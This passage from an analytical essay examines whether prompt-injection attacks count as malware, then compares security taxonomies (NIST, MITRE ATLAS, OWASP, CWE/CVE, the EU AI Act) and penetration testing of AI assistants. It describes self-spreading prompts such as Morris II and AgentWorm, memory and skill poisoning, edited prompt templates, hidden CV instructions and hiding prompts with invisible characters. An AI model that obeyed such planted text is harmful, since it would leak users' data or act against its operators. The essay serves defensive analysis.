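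The share of cases with at least four stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. The increase is real within this sample, but four stages is easy to reach. A prompt that enters the context window, overrides the model's instructions and steals a document has completed three, so it needs only one more. Nassi and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard. Persistence occurs in half of the 36 cases, but lateral movement occurs in only 11, and just two used prompts for command and control. Many of the cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who have a reason to publish elaborate attacks, so the sample is better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers usually do.

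The first version calls promptware "a distinct class of malware", while the second calls it a malware execution mechanism. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) use the later wording in an article for the website Lawfare, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, and say that the final stage determines which type of malware the promptware executes, such as spyware.

This change is significant because a mechanism for executing malware need not itself be malware. The new wording suits attacks in which a prompt leads an agent to download and run a hostile program. Nassi and colleagues describe two such attacks, against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, in which the language model served only as the way in and an ordinary implant took over once it was running. The wording suits the stolen invoices less well, because the email leads the assistant to use a tool it already has, and there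 is no further program to execute.

### Whether a model executes a prompt

A Word macro can be malware even though the processor doesn't run it directly. The processor runs Word, which reads the macro and carries out its instructions. A Python script depends on the Python interpreter in the same way. An obvious objection to the first premise is that the host runs only the model's software and the stranger's mail is just an input, but the need for an interpreter is not enough to exclude prompts.

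A better reason for doubt is that the text of a prompt does not by itself determine what a model will do. A programming language has rules that fix what each command does, so an analyst can often work out what a script will do by reading it. A model's response to an English sentence depends on its training, the rest of the context window, and usually chance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests by a centre at NIST in which agents met planted instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to download or run malware in 49% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for those built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. These models are no longer current, but the gap is far larger than any difference between two working Python interpreters running the same script.

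The premise is still true in a looser sense, because the wording of the prompt determines, more or less reliably, what the application does. But this sense is too broad. The altered photograph of a panda also determined the image classifier's answer, and hardly anyone would say that the classifier executed the photograph. Some prompts are more like programs because they can describe a task with steps and conditions, while a few altered pixels can only push a classifier towards an answer. The calendar invitation, for example, specified what the model should do and after which word.

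The company can switch off macros and still read its documents, but no setting lets the assistant read mail while reliably ignoring any instructions in it.

### Whether persistence and spread make a prompt malware

The second premise is true of some prompts. How long they persist depends on where the application stores them. An email in the archive takes effect only when the software retrieves it, and the software may retrieve newer emails on the same subject instead. Text in an assistant's long-term memory can be added to every conversation. In a 2024 demonstration, text planted on a web page led ChatGPT to save a memory entry with instructions to keep fetching new instructions from a GitHub page, which the attacker could change at any time. Researchers have also put false records of past successes into an agent's memory, and the agent later imitated them on similar tasks. Clearing the memory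 would remove both kinds of entry.

But many prompts do none of this. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's software to approve him for interview. The sentence works at most once and does not spread. Nassi and colleagues' own examples include a car dealer's chatbot that a customer got to agree to sell a car for one dollar, with no actual loss. They also include a cryptocurrency agent that lost about $105,000 after somebody got into its dashboard and queued commands, which looks more like an ordinary break-in than an attack through the text a model reads.

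Ordinary malware doesn't have to spread or persist either. For example, a program can wipe a disk once and then delete itself. The kill chain is useful for working out where to interrupt an attack, but the number of stages an attack completes doesn't determine whether it is malware.

The third premise has the opposite problem, since a thing can do all of this without being malware. In the early 2000s, hoax emails told people that a harmless Windows file was a virus, and asked them to delete it and warn everyone in their address books. The emails persisted in inboxes, spread from person to person and did some damage, but they were not malware, because people carried out the instructions. Replacing the people with a language model makes the hoax automatic, which is a good reason to worry about it more. But the text becomes code only if following English instructions counts as running code,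 and that was the point in dispute.

The stranger's mail meets three of the four conditions for malware. It would take effect in ordinary use of the assistant, without the company's agreement, and its author intends harm. Only the first condition, that there is code, is in doubt. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the mail counts as code, so it helps to look at how security engineers speak about similar cases.

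A hostile SQL command typed into a website's search box meets all four conditions, since SQL is code. Yet engineers call it an injection attack or an exploit, and rarely malware. They do use the vocabulary of malware for some injected scripts, such as the Samy worm of 2005, cited by Nassi and colleagues, which copied itself from profile to profile on the social network MySpace. The difference seems to be that Samy was a lasting object that defenders had to find and remove in many places, while an SQL injection is an event. By this usage, the text in the CV is an attack but not malware, and a prompt that copies itself from one mailbox to another is at least a reasonable candidate for the term "malware".

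Prompt injection is a flaw in the application, distinct from the text that exploits it. Some engineers therefore object that calling it malware blames the wrong thing. Worms have often exploited flaws in server software, and they were still malware even though the manufacturer was responsible for fixing the flaws. Similarly, a particular prompt may be malware, but calling prompt injection itself malware confuses the flaw with the text that exploits it. Nassi and colleagues avoid this confusion by treating prompt injection as only the first stage of an attack.

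### Unreliable effects and changing words

Nassi and colleagues compare promptware with SQL, script and operating-system command injection, and list its outcome as non-deterministic. Ordinary malware can also be unreliable, for example when it depends on the exact version of a program, although some people take promptware's non-determinism to show that a prompt isn't malware. A low success rate also matters less if the text stays in place. A prompt with a one-in-five chance of working each time the assistant reads it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent readings. The uncertainty does undermine analysis, because an engineer who runs a suspicious email through a copy of the assistant and sees nothing happen has learned little.

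Another objection is that the same text is harmless elsewhere, as the stranger's mail is in a mail program without an assistant. But this isn't special to prompts, since a Windows program does nothing on most phones and a macro is harmless in a plain text editor. Quotation raises a subtler problem. A textbook that prints the source code of a virus doesn't infect the reader's computer, but a research paper that prints a working injection prompt might affect an assistant that summarises the paper, even though the researchers meant no harm. This is because the assistant can process a quoted attack in the same way as a real one.

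Prompts also lack a stable signature. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Malware authors also rewrite their code to evade detection, and Cohen's definition of a virus allows for such changes. Real attackers often reuse the same text, as the copies of the FRUITSHELL comment show. But an attacker has far more freedom to reword a sentence than to disguise a program, which has to keep working. This makes prompts harder to detect than most malware, but it doesn't determine whether they are malware themselves.

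### Morris II and prompts that copy themselves

The best-known example of a prompt that spreads is Morris II, named after a computer worm of 1988. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an email containing text that is meant to override the model's instructions and asks the model to copy the whole text into its reply, along with private information from the user's other emails. An assistant stores the email in its archive. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the software retrieves the email and the model includes the text and the private information in the draft. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's archive will hold a copy of the text.

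The researchers tested this with an email program they had built, using 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The program first had to retrieve the planted email, and how often it did so depended heavily on the email's opening words. When the program retrieved 70% of an employee's emails for each draft, it picked up the planted email 77.1% of the time if that email began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it began with a friendly greeting. With 20 emails in the context window, retrieval, copying and theft all succeeded in about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts.

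Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends on how many people each infected user passes it to. If $n$ is the number of assistant-written mails that he sends to people who use a similar assistant and are not yet infected, and $p$ is the chance that each one passes the prompt on, the expected number of new infections is

$$R = np.$$

With $p = 0.2$, he has to send more than five such mails for $R$ to exceed 1. But the copied text and the stolen information are visible in the draft. If users notice and delete the text three times out of four, $p$ falls to 0.05 and he has to send more than 20. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could hide the prompt with invisible characters, though the stolen information would still show. Users would lose this protection if the assistant sent replies without showing them to anybody.

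The prompt can also degrade as models copy it. In a simulated chain of 20 employees, when the software had retrieved the prompt, copying and theft still worked in over 90% of cases up to the 11th step. They then became less reliable. At the 20th step, the success rate was about 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the recipient doesn't have to click on anything, but the application has to store and retrieve the mail automatically, and in some tests a user still had to send the draft. The stolen information went to the next recipients rather than to the attacker. This was a laboratory demonstration, and because Nassi co-wrote both papers, it is not independent support for the promptware argument.

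Morris II nevertheless comes closer to malware than anything else that consists only of text. It persists, copies itself and does harm. As with a worm, deleting the first email would not be enough, because any remaining copy could infect the archive again. The researchers' detector looks for this copying by comparing each draft with the emails that went into it and raising an alarm if they are too similar. In their test, it caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. It did less well on emails from a different source, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

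Later papers examine attacks that use agents' own files rather than email archives. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. A message leads an agent to write the attacker's text into a file that it reads at every start, and then to pass the text on to other agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the text survived all five restarts in each of 90 further tests. Blocking the harmful command did not stop the text from persisting and spreading, so an agent could carry it without showing any sign of it. Running agents in temporary, isolated environments stopped the full sequence in every test. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports similar spread between different agent frameworks through files that agents reload.

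The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is ordinary malware that uses a language model as a tool. It queries the model for ways to break into each machine it finds, and installs a copy of the model on machines powerful enough to run it. On a deliberately vulnerable test network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 in seven days. Morris II, by contrast, puts no program on any host and relies entirely on the victims' own assistants.

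### Amazon's Q extension and malicious skills

In July 2025, someone got a change into the public source code of Amazon's Q extension, which adds an AI assistant to a popular code editor, and Amazon distributed the change to users. It was meant to start the assistant on the user's computer and prompt it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error prevented the added code from running.

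The change that launched the assistant was ordinary program code, although people sometimes cite this incident as a prompt injection. The code was meant to run without the users' agreement and destroy their data, so it was malware, even though a mistake made it fail. Its payload was the prompt, which the model would have turned into commands. If the attacker had put the same sentences in a document that the assistant later summarised, this would have been indirect prompt injection with no malware involved. The mistake also shows how the code and the prompt differ, since one syntax error can stop a program completely but a prompt with a spelling mistake would probably still have worked.

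Skills, which are packages that teach an agent a task such as filling in a tax form, are a harder case. They contain written instructions and often scripts, and users download them from public registries much as engineers download models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 2026 study of 98,380 skills from two registries. The researchers screened the files automatically, ran the suspicious ones and had experts review the results. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about one in 630, and attributed 54.1% of these to a single actor who imitated well-known brands. Some of the 157 stole data, while others took control of the agent. The registries removed them all after the researchers reported them.

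If a skill contains a script that steals passwords, the script is malware regardless of the text around it. The interesting case is a skill that contains only text, such as instructions for filling in a form, with an added instruction to send a copy to an outside address. An assistant should treat a stranger's email as data, but an agent is supposed to follow a skill, which the user installed for that purpose. Even a perfect way to separate instructions from data, as parameterised queries do for databases, would not help, because the hostile line is in the place where instructions belong.

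A text-only skill of this kind closely resembles a Trojan horse. If any plain text deserves to be called malware, this does, and a registry has good reason to treat it as malware by checking skills before publication and removing bad ones from users' machines. The checks would have to be different, though, because a scanner that looks only for hostile code would miss the extra line, and whether the line is hostile may depend on whose address it contains.

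## Published taxonomies and the criterion each one uses

A registry that removes a malicious skill may want to warn other registries, the makers of the agents that ran it and perhaps a regulator. Each may record the skill under a different heading, such as supply-chain attack, prompt injection or malware. Several organisations publish taxonomies that could make such records comparable, but these taxonomies classify many attacks differently, mainly because some sort by the attacker's goal and others by the attacker's method, the mistake that allowed the attack, or the product that needs fixing.

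### What a taxonomy should do

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, dealt with the same problem for ordinary computer incidents. Organisations could not combine or compare their records because each used its own terms. The project involved the CERT Coordination Center, which a US defence research agency had founded after the Internet worm of 1988 to coordinate responses to such incidents. Howard and Longstaff wanted a taxonomy with six properties:

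- *Mutually exclusive*: an incident that belongs in one class belongs in no other.
- *Exhaustive*: the classes together cover every possibility.
- *Unambiguous*: the classes are precise enough to leave no doubt about where an incident goes.
- *Repeatable*: a second analyst puts the incident in the same class as the first.
- *Accepted*: the classes are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them.
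- *Useful*: the classes help people understand the field.

They expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these, especially since information about incidents is often imprecise.

The simplest kind of taxonomy is a list of defined terms. One such list has 24, including viruses, Trojan horses, logic bombs, password sniffing and dumpster diving. A virus can contain a logic bomb, so these terms overlap. Even if they didn't, one attack would still belong under several terms, because attackers usually combine methods.

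Sorting attacks by their result removes much of this overlap, since most attacks corrupt information, leak it or deny someone a service. But these three classes don't tell a defender much. Stealing invoices through a company's mail assistant would be in the same class as stealing them with a program on a laptop, although the company would have to limit the assistant's permissions in the first case and remove the program from the laptop in the second.

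Howard and Longstaff instead divided an incident into parts. An *event* is an action directed at a target. An *attack* also includes the tool, the vulnerability and the unauthorised result, and an *incident* adds the attackers and their objectives. For the stolen invoices, the tool is the text of the stranger's mail, the vulnerability is that the assistant may follow it, the target is the company's mail, and the result is a leak. Two analysts who disagree about whether the mail is malware could still describe most of these parts the same way.

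A later paper, CESNET's *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, cites this scheme as an example of taxonomies that rarely change and so fail to keep up with new types of incident. The criticism is fair for any fixed list of tools or vulnerabilities. Hardly anyone in 1998, for example, would have listed a politely worded email as a tool for stealing files. The scheme's division into parts has aged better, and it helps explain why current schemes differ, because each gives most weight to a different part.

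### NIST's taxonomy and the attacker's objective

Vassilev and colleagues, in the taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025, classify an attack along five dimensions:

1. the type of system, which is either predictive, like the attachment classifier, or generative, like the mail assistant;
2. the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens;
3. the attacker's goals, in terms of the property of the system he wants to violate;
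4. his capabilities and access;
5. his knowledge of the system.

The altered PDF that got through Gmail was an attack on a deployed predictive model. The attacker needed control over the input and aimed to make the model give a wrong answer, which Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation.

The fifth dimension is less clear. Most people would call the attack white-box because the researchers had Magika's weights. But Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including the training data. Under their definitions, someone who has the model but not its training data is a gray-box attacker, so an analyst who follows them closely could classify the attack as gray-box.

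Recording capabilities separately is useful to a defender. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. Anyone who can email the company has some control over both, because the company retrains its classifier on the attachments it receives. It could remove strangers' control over the training data by no longer training on their mail.

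The taxonomy includes an attack based on its mechanism, because adversarial machine learning covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine-learning systems. It also has an index that numbers each attack. The index's main headings are mostly attackers' objectives: availability, integrity, privacy and, for generative systems, misuse. The other heading, supply chain, is a route to any of these objectives.

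The classes in this index overlap. Prompt injection appears under all four objectives, because an attacker can use injected text to stop an assistant from working, falsify its answers, steal data or get around its restrictions. In the generative half of the index, 13 numbered attacks appear in 20 places. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain, so an analyst who has found an altered model but doesn't know what the attacker wanted could choose any of the three. Some of these oddities may be mistakes, since NIST has warned since June 2025, in its record of the publication by Vassilev and colleagues, of an error on the page where the index begins.

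Vassilev and colleagues follow the machine-learning literature in using *privacy* as a heading where traditional security taxonomies use *confidentiality*, and they include the theft of a model's weights under privacy. A security team that searches its records for confidentiality breaches could miss a stolen model filed under that heading.

A more serious difficulty is that the boundary of the whole taxonomy is unclear. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies", but under model poisoning they include supply-chain attacks in which "malicious code may be added to the model" by a supplier. If the code only changes what the model computes, as in an architectural backdoor, the two statements are consistent. If it opens a remote shell when the engineer loads the file, it exploits the way Python loads objects and has nothing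 to do with statistics. Such an attack would match their description of model poisoning but fall outside their definition of the field.

A company that uses the taxonomy as a checklist and tests its classifier against every numbered attack might reasonably believe it has covered hostile model files, because model poisoning is on the list. But its testers might have examined only the model's answers, not what the file did to the host.

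### ATT&CK, ATLAS and the attacker's behaviour

MITRE maintains both the catalogue of software weaknesses that includes business logic errors and ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do. ATT&CK divides an intrusion into *tactics*, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and *techniques*, which are ways to achieve them. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also lists 971 pieces of software that attackers use, and catalogues these programs separately from what attackers do with them. The release adds AI-related techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

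MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) applies ATT&CK's method to attacks on AI systems. Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

A behaviour catalogue does not need exclusive classes, because an attack usually has several steps and each can have its own entry. For the Gmail attack, an analyst could record that the researchers acquired a public model, used its weights to craft adversarial data, and evaded an AI model. If a criminal had sent the file, the analyst would record the malware's actions on the victim's computer under ATT&CK. The record would include both the malware and the adversarial input, without the analyst having to choose one as the real attack.

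MITRE also grades each ATLAS technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, according to how close real attackers have come to using it. Evading a model is graded realized, the highest grade, but optimising an input with full access to the model is only demonstrated. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view that real attackers get past models without computing gradients. Poisoning training data and putting malware in a model file are realized, whereas changing a model's architecture is only demonstrated.

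The grade for indirect prompt injection, also "demonstrated", looks too low. Talos has found many pieces of malware containing text for AI analysts, and at least some came from real attackers. MITRE may want evidence that an injection worked, not just that someone tried it, or the entry may be out of date, since MITRE last edited it in May 2026.

The main weakness of ATLAS for separating malware from model-logic attacks is its technique "Manipulate AI Model", which has four variants: changing the weights, changing the architecture, embedding malware, and editing the logic that builds prompts. The grouping makes sense for someone who tracks behaviour, because in each case the attacker can obtain a model file, alter it and pass it on. It is less helpful to responders. If the file contained malware, they have to search the host for whatever it installed, but if only the weights changed, that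 search will probably find nothing. A count by main technique alone omits the variant, which is the distinction that matters most to responders.

Two of MITRE's entries also overlap. Poisoning training data is a separate technique, but the entry for poisoning a model includes training it on poisoned data. One analyst might classify such an attack as data poisoning because the attacker tampered only with the data, while another might call it model poisoning because the attack succeeded only once the model had changed.

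MITRE added the variant that covers edits to prompt-building logic in July 2026. Some model files, including those in the GGUF format, contain a template that the surrounding software uses to combine the system prompt, the user's question and other text in the format the model needs. An attacker who edits the template can add instructions to every conversation.

This case is hard to place in the division between attacks that alter a model and attacks that leave it unchanged. The weights and graph are intact, and the added text works much like a prompt injection. But the company can't remove the text by deleting an email or filtering its input. It has to replace the file, as it would after an attack that altered the model. Comparing only the weights and graph with a trusted copy would miss the change, so the engineers should compare the rest of the file too.

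MITRE has also widened its use of the word *execution*. It defines the Execution tactic in ATLAS as a set of techniques that result in attacker-controlled code running on a system. Since July, however, its "User Execution" technique has also covered loading a file whose only effect is "malicious AI behavior". This comes close to the promptware argument that a language model executes text. The change doesn't settle whether that text is malware, and MITRE still uses the name "Embed Malware" for putting malicious code in a model file.

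ATT&CK and ATLAS no longer match completely. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS still had one tactic for both in July. The distinction would be useful in ATLAS too, because a comment that describes malware as a prime number generator is an attempt to hide it, while a request for help with a nuclear weapon is an attempt to stop the scanner from working.

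### OWASP's lists and the risks of an application

OWASP writes for people who build and run applications. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks, with prompt injection first. Other entries include supply-chain problems, poisoned data or models, and *excessive agency*, which means giving an assistant more permissions or independence than its task requires. An older OWASP list for machine learning in general puts adversarial inputs first, which it calls "input manipulation".

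Risks include more than attacks. The list for language models, for example, also includes misinformation, which can happen when nobody is attacking. The list is therefore useful for reviewing an application before release, but not for counting attacks.

The invoice theft would come under at least two of OWASP's headings, prompt injection and excessive agency. The overlap is useful because a company that recorded only prompt injection might spend months looking for a better filter. Recording excessive agency as well would direct attention to the assistant's permissions, which are easier to fix.

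### CWE, CVE and the flaw that needs fixing

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts weaknesses by root cause, meaning the mistake in design or programming that makes an attack possible. The entry for adversarial inputs is CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle inputs altered to fool them.

MITRE's entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, dates from November 2024. It describes the mistake of building a prompt from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies this as a form of command injection, although David C advises engineers against that comparison because it leads them to look for a complete fix.

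MITRE's advice on fixing the weakness partly supports his concern. Its first recommendation, which it rates as highly effective, is to remove misleading or dangerous characters from the input. In MITRE's example, a program asks a language model to explain the difference between two weaknesses. The user is supposed to enter two CWE numbers, but an attacker enters a number followed by a request for a poem about parrots. The programmer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. The company's assistant can't use the same check, because a customer's mail has no fixed format and a request to forward an invoice contains no dangerous characters.

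In a second example, a developer puts a secret code in the system prompt of a joke-telling assistant, and a user gets the assistant to reveal it. MITRE suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, but also recommends redesigning the application so the prompt doesn't need to contain the secret. The redesign is much more dependable, because the model never receives the code and so can't reveal it.

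The stranger's mail to the company may not belong under CWE-1427. MITRE warns that another entry may fit better if the main problem was a third-party source that the application should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. This is reasonable in a catalogue of root causes. If the company's main mistake was to let the assistant act on a stranger's mail without approval, the weakness lies in the assistant's permissions, however the attacker worded the text. But it means that an attack doesn't always belong under the entry that shares its most common name.

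Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is narrower still. It assigns a number to a flaw in a particular product, so that the product's maker and users know they are discussing the same flaw. Neither the stranger's email nor a piece of malware would receive a CVE number, though each might exploit a flaw that has one.

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in an online vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025. This flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion or problem report with restricted access). It affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and the first unaffected releases were 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

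EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is closer to the invoice example. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email that later led the assistant to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. The CVE number identifies the flaw in Copilot, so it would stay the same however an attacker worded the email.

GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 through August 2026. The newest is in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0, where a prompt injection could bypass the step where a user approves commands. A vendor can fix such an approval step without making the model better at ignoring hostile text. A CVE entry with a fixed version therefore shows only that one known way to do damage with prompt injection should be closed, and prompt injection may still work on the product.

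Nineteen is also a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. One flaw can allow thousands of attacks, some indirect injections are probably recorded under a different CWE entry, and a flaw in an assistant that a company built for its own use would normally not get a CVE number.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, is meant to link flaws to the matching attacks and defences. Its page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, links the flaw to no attack technique or countermeasure. MITRE describes the part of the page that shows these links as experimental, so they may come later. For now, a security team has to find the matching ATLAS entry itself.

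### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

The Act's list mixes several criteria. Data poisoning is a method, a confidentiality attack is defined by its aim, and a model flaw is a weakness that may exist without an attacker. A legislator needs exclusive classes less than a taxonomist does, because a provider must deal with all the relevant threats anyway. Coverage matters more, and the list doesn't name prompt injection. A regulator could treat prompt injection as an input designed to make a model err, which is how the Act describes adversarial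 examples. However, an assistant that forwards invoices at an attacker's request has arguably done its task correctly, but for the wrong person. The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's use is therefore a safer basis for covering prompt injection.

The company's attachment classifier and mail assistant are probably not high-risk systems under the Act. Software that screens job applications generally is, so its provider would have to consider applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

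### Five attacks under each scheme

The table applies these schemes to a hostile model file, an adversarial attachment, poisoned training data, an altered computational graph and a prompt injection by mail. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially in the rows for CWE and the AI Act.

| Scheme | Model file that opens a remote shell | Malicious attachment that fools a classifier | Poisoned training set | Altered graph | Mail that commands an assistant |
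|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | model poisoning by a supplier, or outside the taxonomy | evasion | data poisoning | model poisoning | indirect prompt injection |
| ATLAS | Embed Malware | Evade AI Model | Training Data Poisoning | Modify AI Model Architecture | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect |
| OWASP | supply-chain attack | input manipulation | data poisoning | model poisoning | prompt injection |
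| CWE | unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502) | poor handling of adversarial inputs (CWE-1039) | depends on which check was missing | depends on which check was missing | CWE-1427, or a weakness in trust or permissions |
| CVE | a flaw in the loader, if there is one | a flaw in the detector, if its maker accepts it as one | a flaw in the software that let the data in, if any | a flaw in the software that let the change in, if any | a flaw in the assistant |
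| AI Act, Article 15(5) | general duty of resilience | adversarial examples | data poisoning | model poisoning, if the company trains the model further | not named |

ATT&CK would add the attack steps outside the model, such as the commands an intruder sends through the remote shell or what the malicious attachment does once an employee opens it.

The first three schemes largely agree on how to classify the attachment and the poisoned training set, though OWASP uses the name input manipulation for what NIST and ATLAS call evasion. Researchers have studied both attacks for many years, and each involves one familiar method. However, *evasion* describes only what the attachment did to the classifier, so an analyst who recorded nothing else would leave out the malware.

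The schemes differ most in how they classify the model file that opens a remote shell. ATLAS classifies it as malware inside a manipulated model, OWASP's list as a supplier problem, and CWE as a mistake in the software that loads it. These classifications are compatible because each covers a different part of the incident, in Howard and Longstaff's sense. Someone made a hostile file, a supplier passed it on, and a loader ran it.

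This pickle file may not exploit any flaw that would receive a CVE number. Pickle can call functions by design, and Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust. If the same hostile code got past a loader whose maker advertised it as safe, the loader would have a flaw and could receive a CVE number. A company that looked only for known CVEs would find the second problem and miss the first, even though both could do the same damage to the engineer's machine.

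ATLAS has an entry for the altered graph, but an analyst using NIST's index has to put it with other kinds of model poisoning, including malicious updates in federated learning. Retraining on clean data may remove the effect of those updates but leave the graph altered. NIST's broader class is easier to apply consistently because the analyst doesn't need to know how the model was changed, but it is less useful for deciding how to repair the model.

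Dividing incidents into parts leaves some disagreements unresolved. Vassilev and colleagues can't consistently exclude attacks on the host while counting all malicious code in a model as model poisoning. MITRE and David C give conflicting advice about whether to treat prompt injection as command injection, and an engineer who follows one will put more work into cleaning input than one who follows the other. Recording more details about an incident would not resolve either problem.

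For its own records, the company could note the attacker's technique from ATLAS, the weakness from CWE and the CVE number if there is one. It should also record whether hostile code ran on a host and whether the model file changed. None of the schemes is organized mainly around both questions, but the answers determine what the company has to inspect first.

### Whether two analysts would agree

Repeatability is harder to achieve in a taxonomy than to claim, and incident responders have been cautious about it. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for incident-response teams, warns that an incident can belong to several of its classes. It also advises organisations that exchange records to use only the main categories, because sharing subcategories would cause confusion. This advice comes from experience and does not measure how often analysts disagree.

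To measure it, two analysts could classify the same incidents separately. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because they will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one class is very common. A standard correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each class. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

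Suppose two analysts classify 100 attacks, and each labels 90 as prompt injection and 10 as data poisoning. By chance, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of them. If they agree on 86, $\kappa$ is only $(0.86 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.22$. They would agree on 83 cases of prompt injection but only three of poisoning, and each would label as poisoning seven attacks that the other labeled as prompt injection. The 86% agreement would make the taxonomy look reliable, even though which attacks were classified as poisoning would depend heavily on the analyst.

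This calculation assumes one label per incident. With ATLAS or OWASP's lists, where several labels are normal, the researchers should calculate agreement separately for each label. Otherwise, if two analysts both recorded the prompt injection but only one recorded the excessive permissions, they would count as disagreeing completely.

The level of agreement also depends on which incidents are chosen. Clear cases, such as a sticker on a road sign, would produce high agreement under almost any scheme, while a test of only hostile model files, edited templates and text-only skills would produce low agreement under every scheme. The fairest sample would be consecutive incidents from a real security team, with both analysts given the same written evidence. If most disagreements were between two classes, such as poisoned data and poisoned models, the team could rewrite those two definitions and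 keep the rest of the scheme.

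## What each class requires of a security test

Once a company's analysts have agreed what kind of attack worries them, they need to find out whether it would work on the company's own classifier or assistant. They usually do this with a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission and report how far they got.

### What a penetration test proves

A good finding includes a weakness, a path an attacker could take to reach it, and the impact. For example, a tester might report that the company's mail server lacks a security update, that anyone on the internet can exploit this, and that she used it to read the payroll. Allahbakhsh and colleagues value this standard of evidence because a list of possible weaknesses doesn't show that an attacker could do anything with them; a missing update may be harmless if nobody can reach the server.

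A security tester normally demonstrates impact by gaining control over a resource, such as by running commands on a server, copying a restricted file or obtaining administrator rights, and another engineer can repeat the steps and get the same result. Getting malware past an attachment classifier produces no evidence of this kind. The attacker has no access to the computer the classifier runs on, and the classifier has turned a file into a probability as usual, so a tester who looks only for stolen passwords and open shells would miss the attack.

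### Penetration without a break-in

Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an AI system as penetrated if an attacker, within a stated threat model, could realistically make its model behave in a way that defeats an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack. A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can access, and so determines which attacks are feasible. Changing a model's weights counts as penetration if the attacker could have got into the repository, but not if they can only send email.

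One example is an assistant that summarises alerts for a security team, looks up threat reports and recommends how serious each incident is. Its objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no account and can't change the model, but can choose some of the text the assistant reads, such as file names, web addresses and email headers.

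Before they start, the testers write down what will count as failure. For example, the assistant fails if it recommends closing an incident despite evidence of a break-in, or leaves that evidence out of its summary, but not if it writes a clumsy sentence. The testers first give the assistant an alert they know is serious, without any planted text, to confirm that it escalates the incident. They then add the planted text and repeat the run many times, recording the model version, the settings, the documents retrieved and what happened to the incident.

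The same planted sentence could lead to several findings. If the assistant repeatedly recommends closing the incident, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If it does so only under certain permissions, the penetration depends on those permissions. If the attacker's claim appears in the summary but an analyst still gets the alert, the assistant is susceptible to influence, but the testers have not penetrated it. If the assistant downgrades the alert without any planted text, it has a quality problem that may have nothing to do with security.

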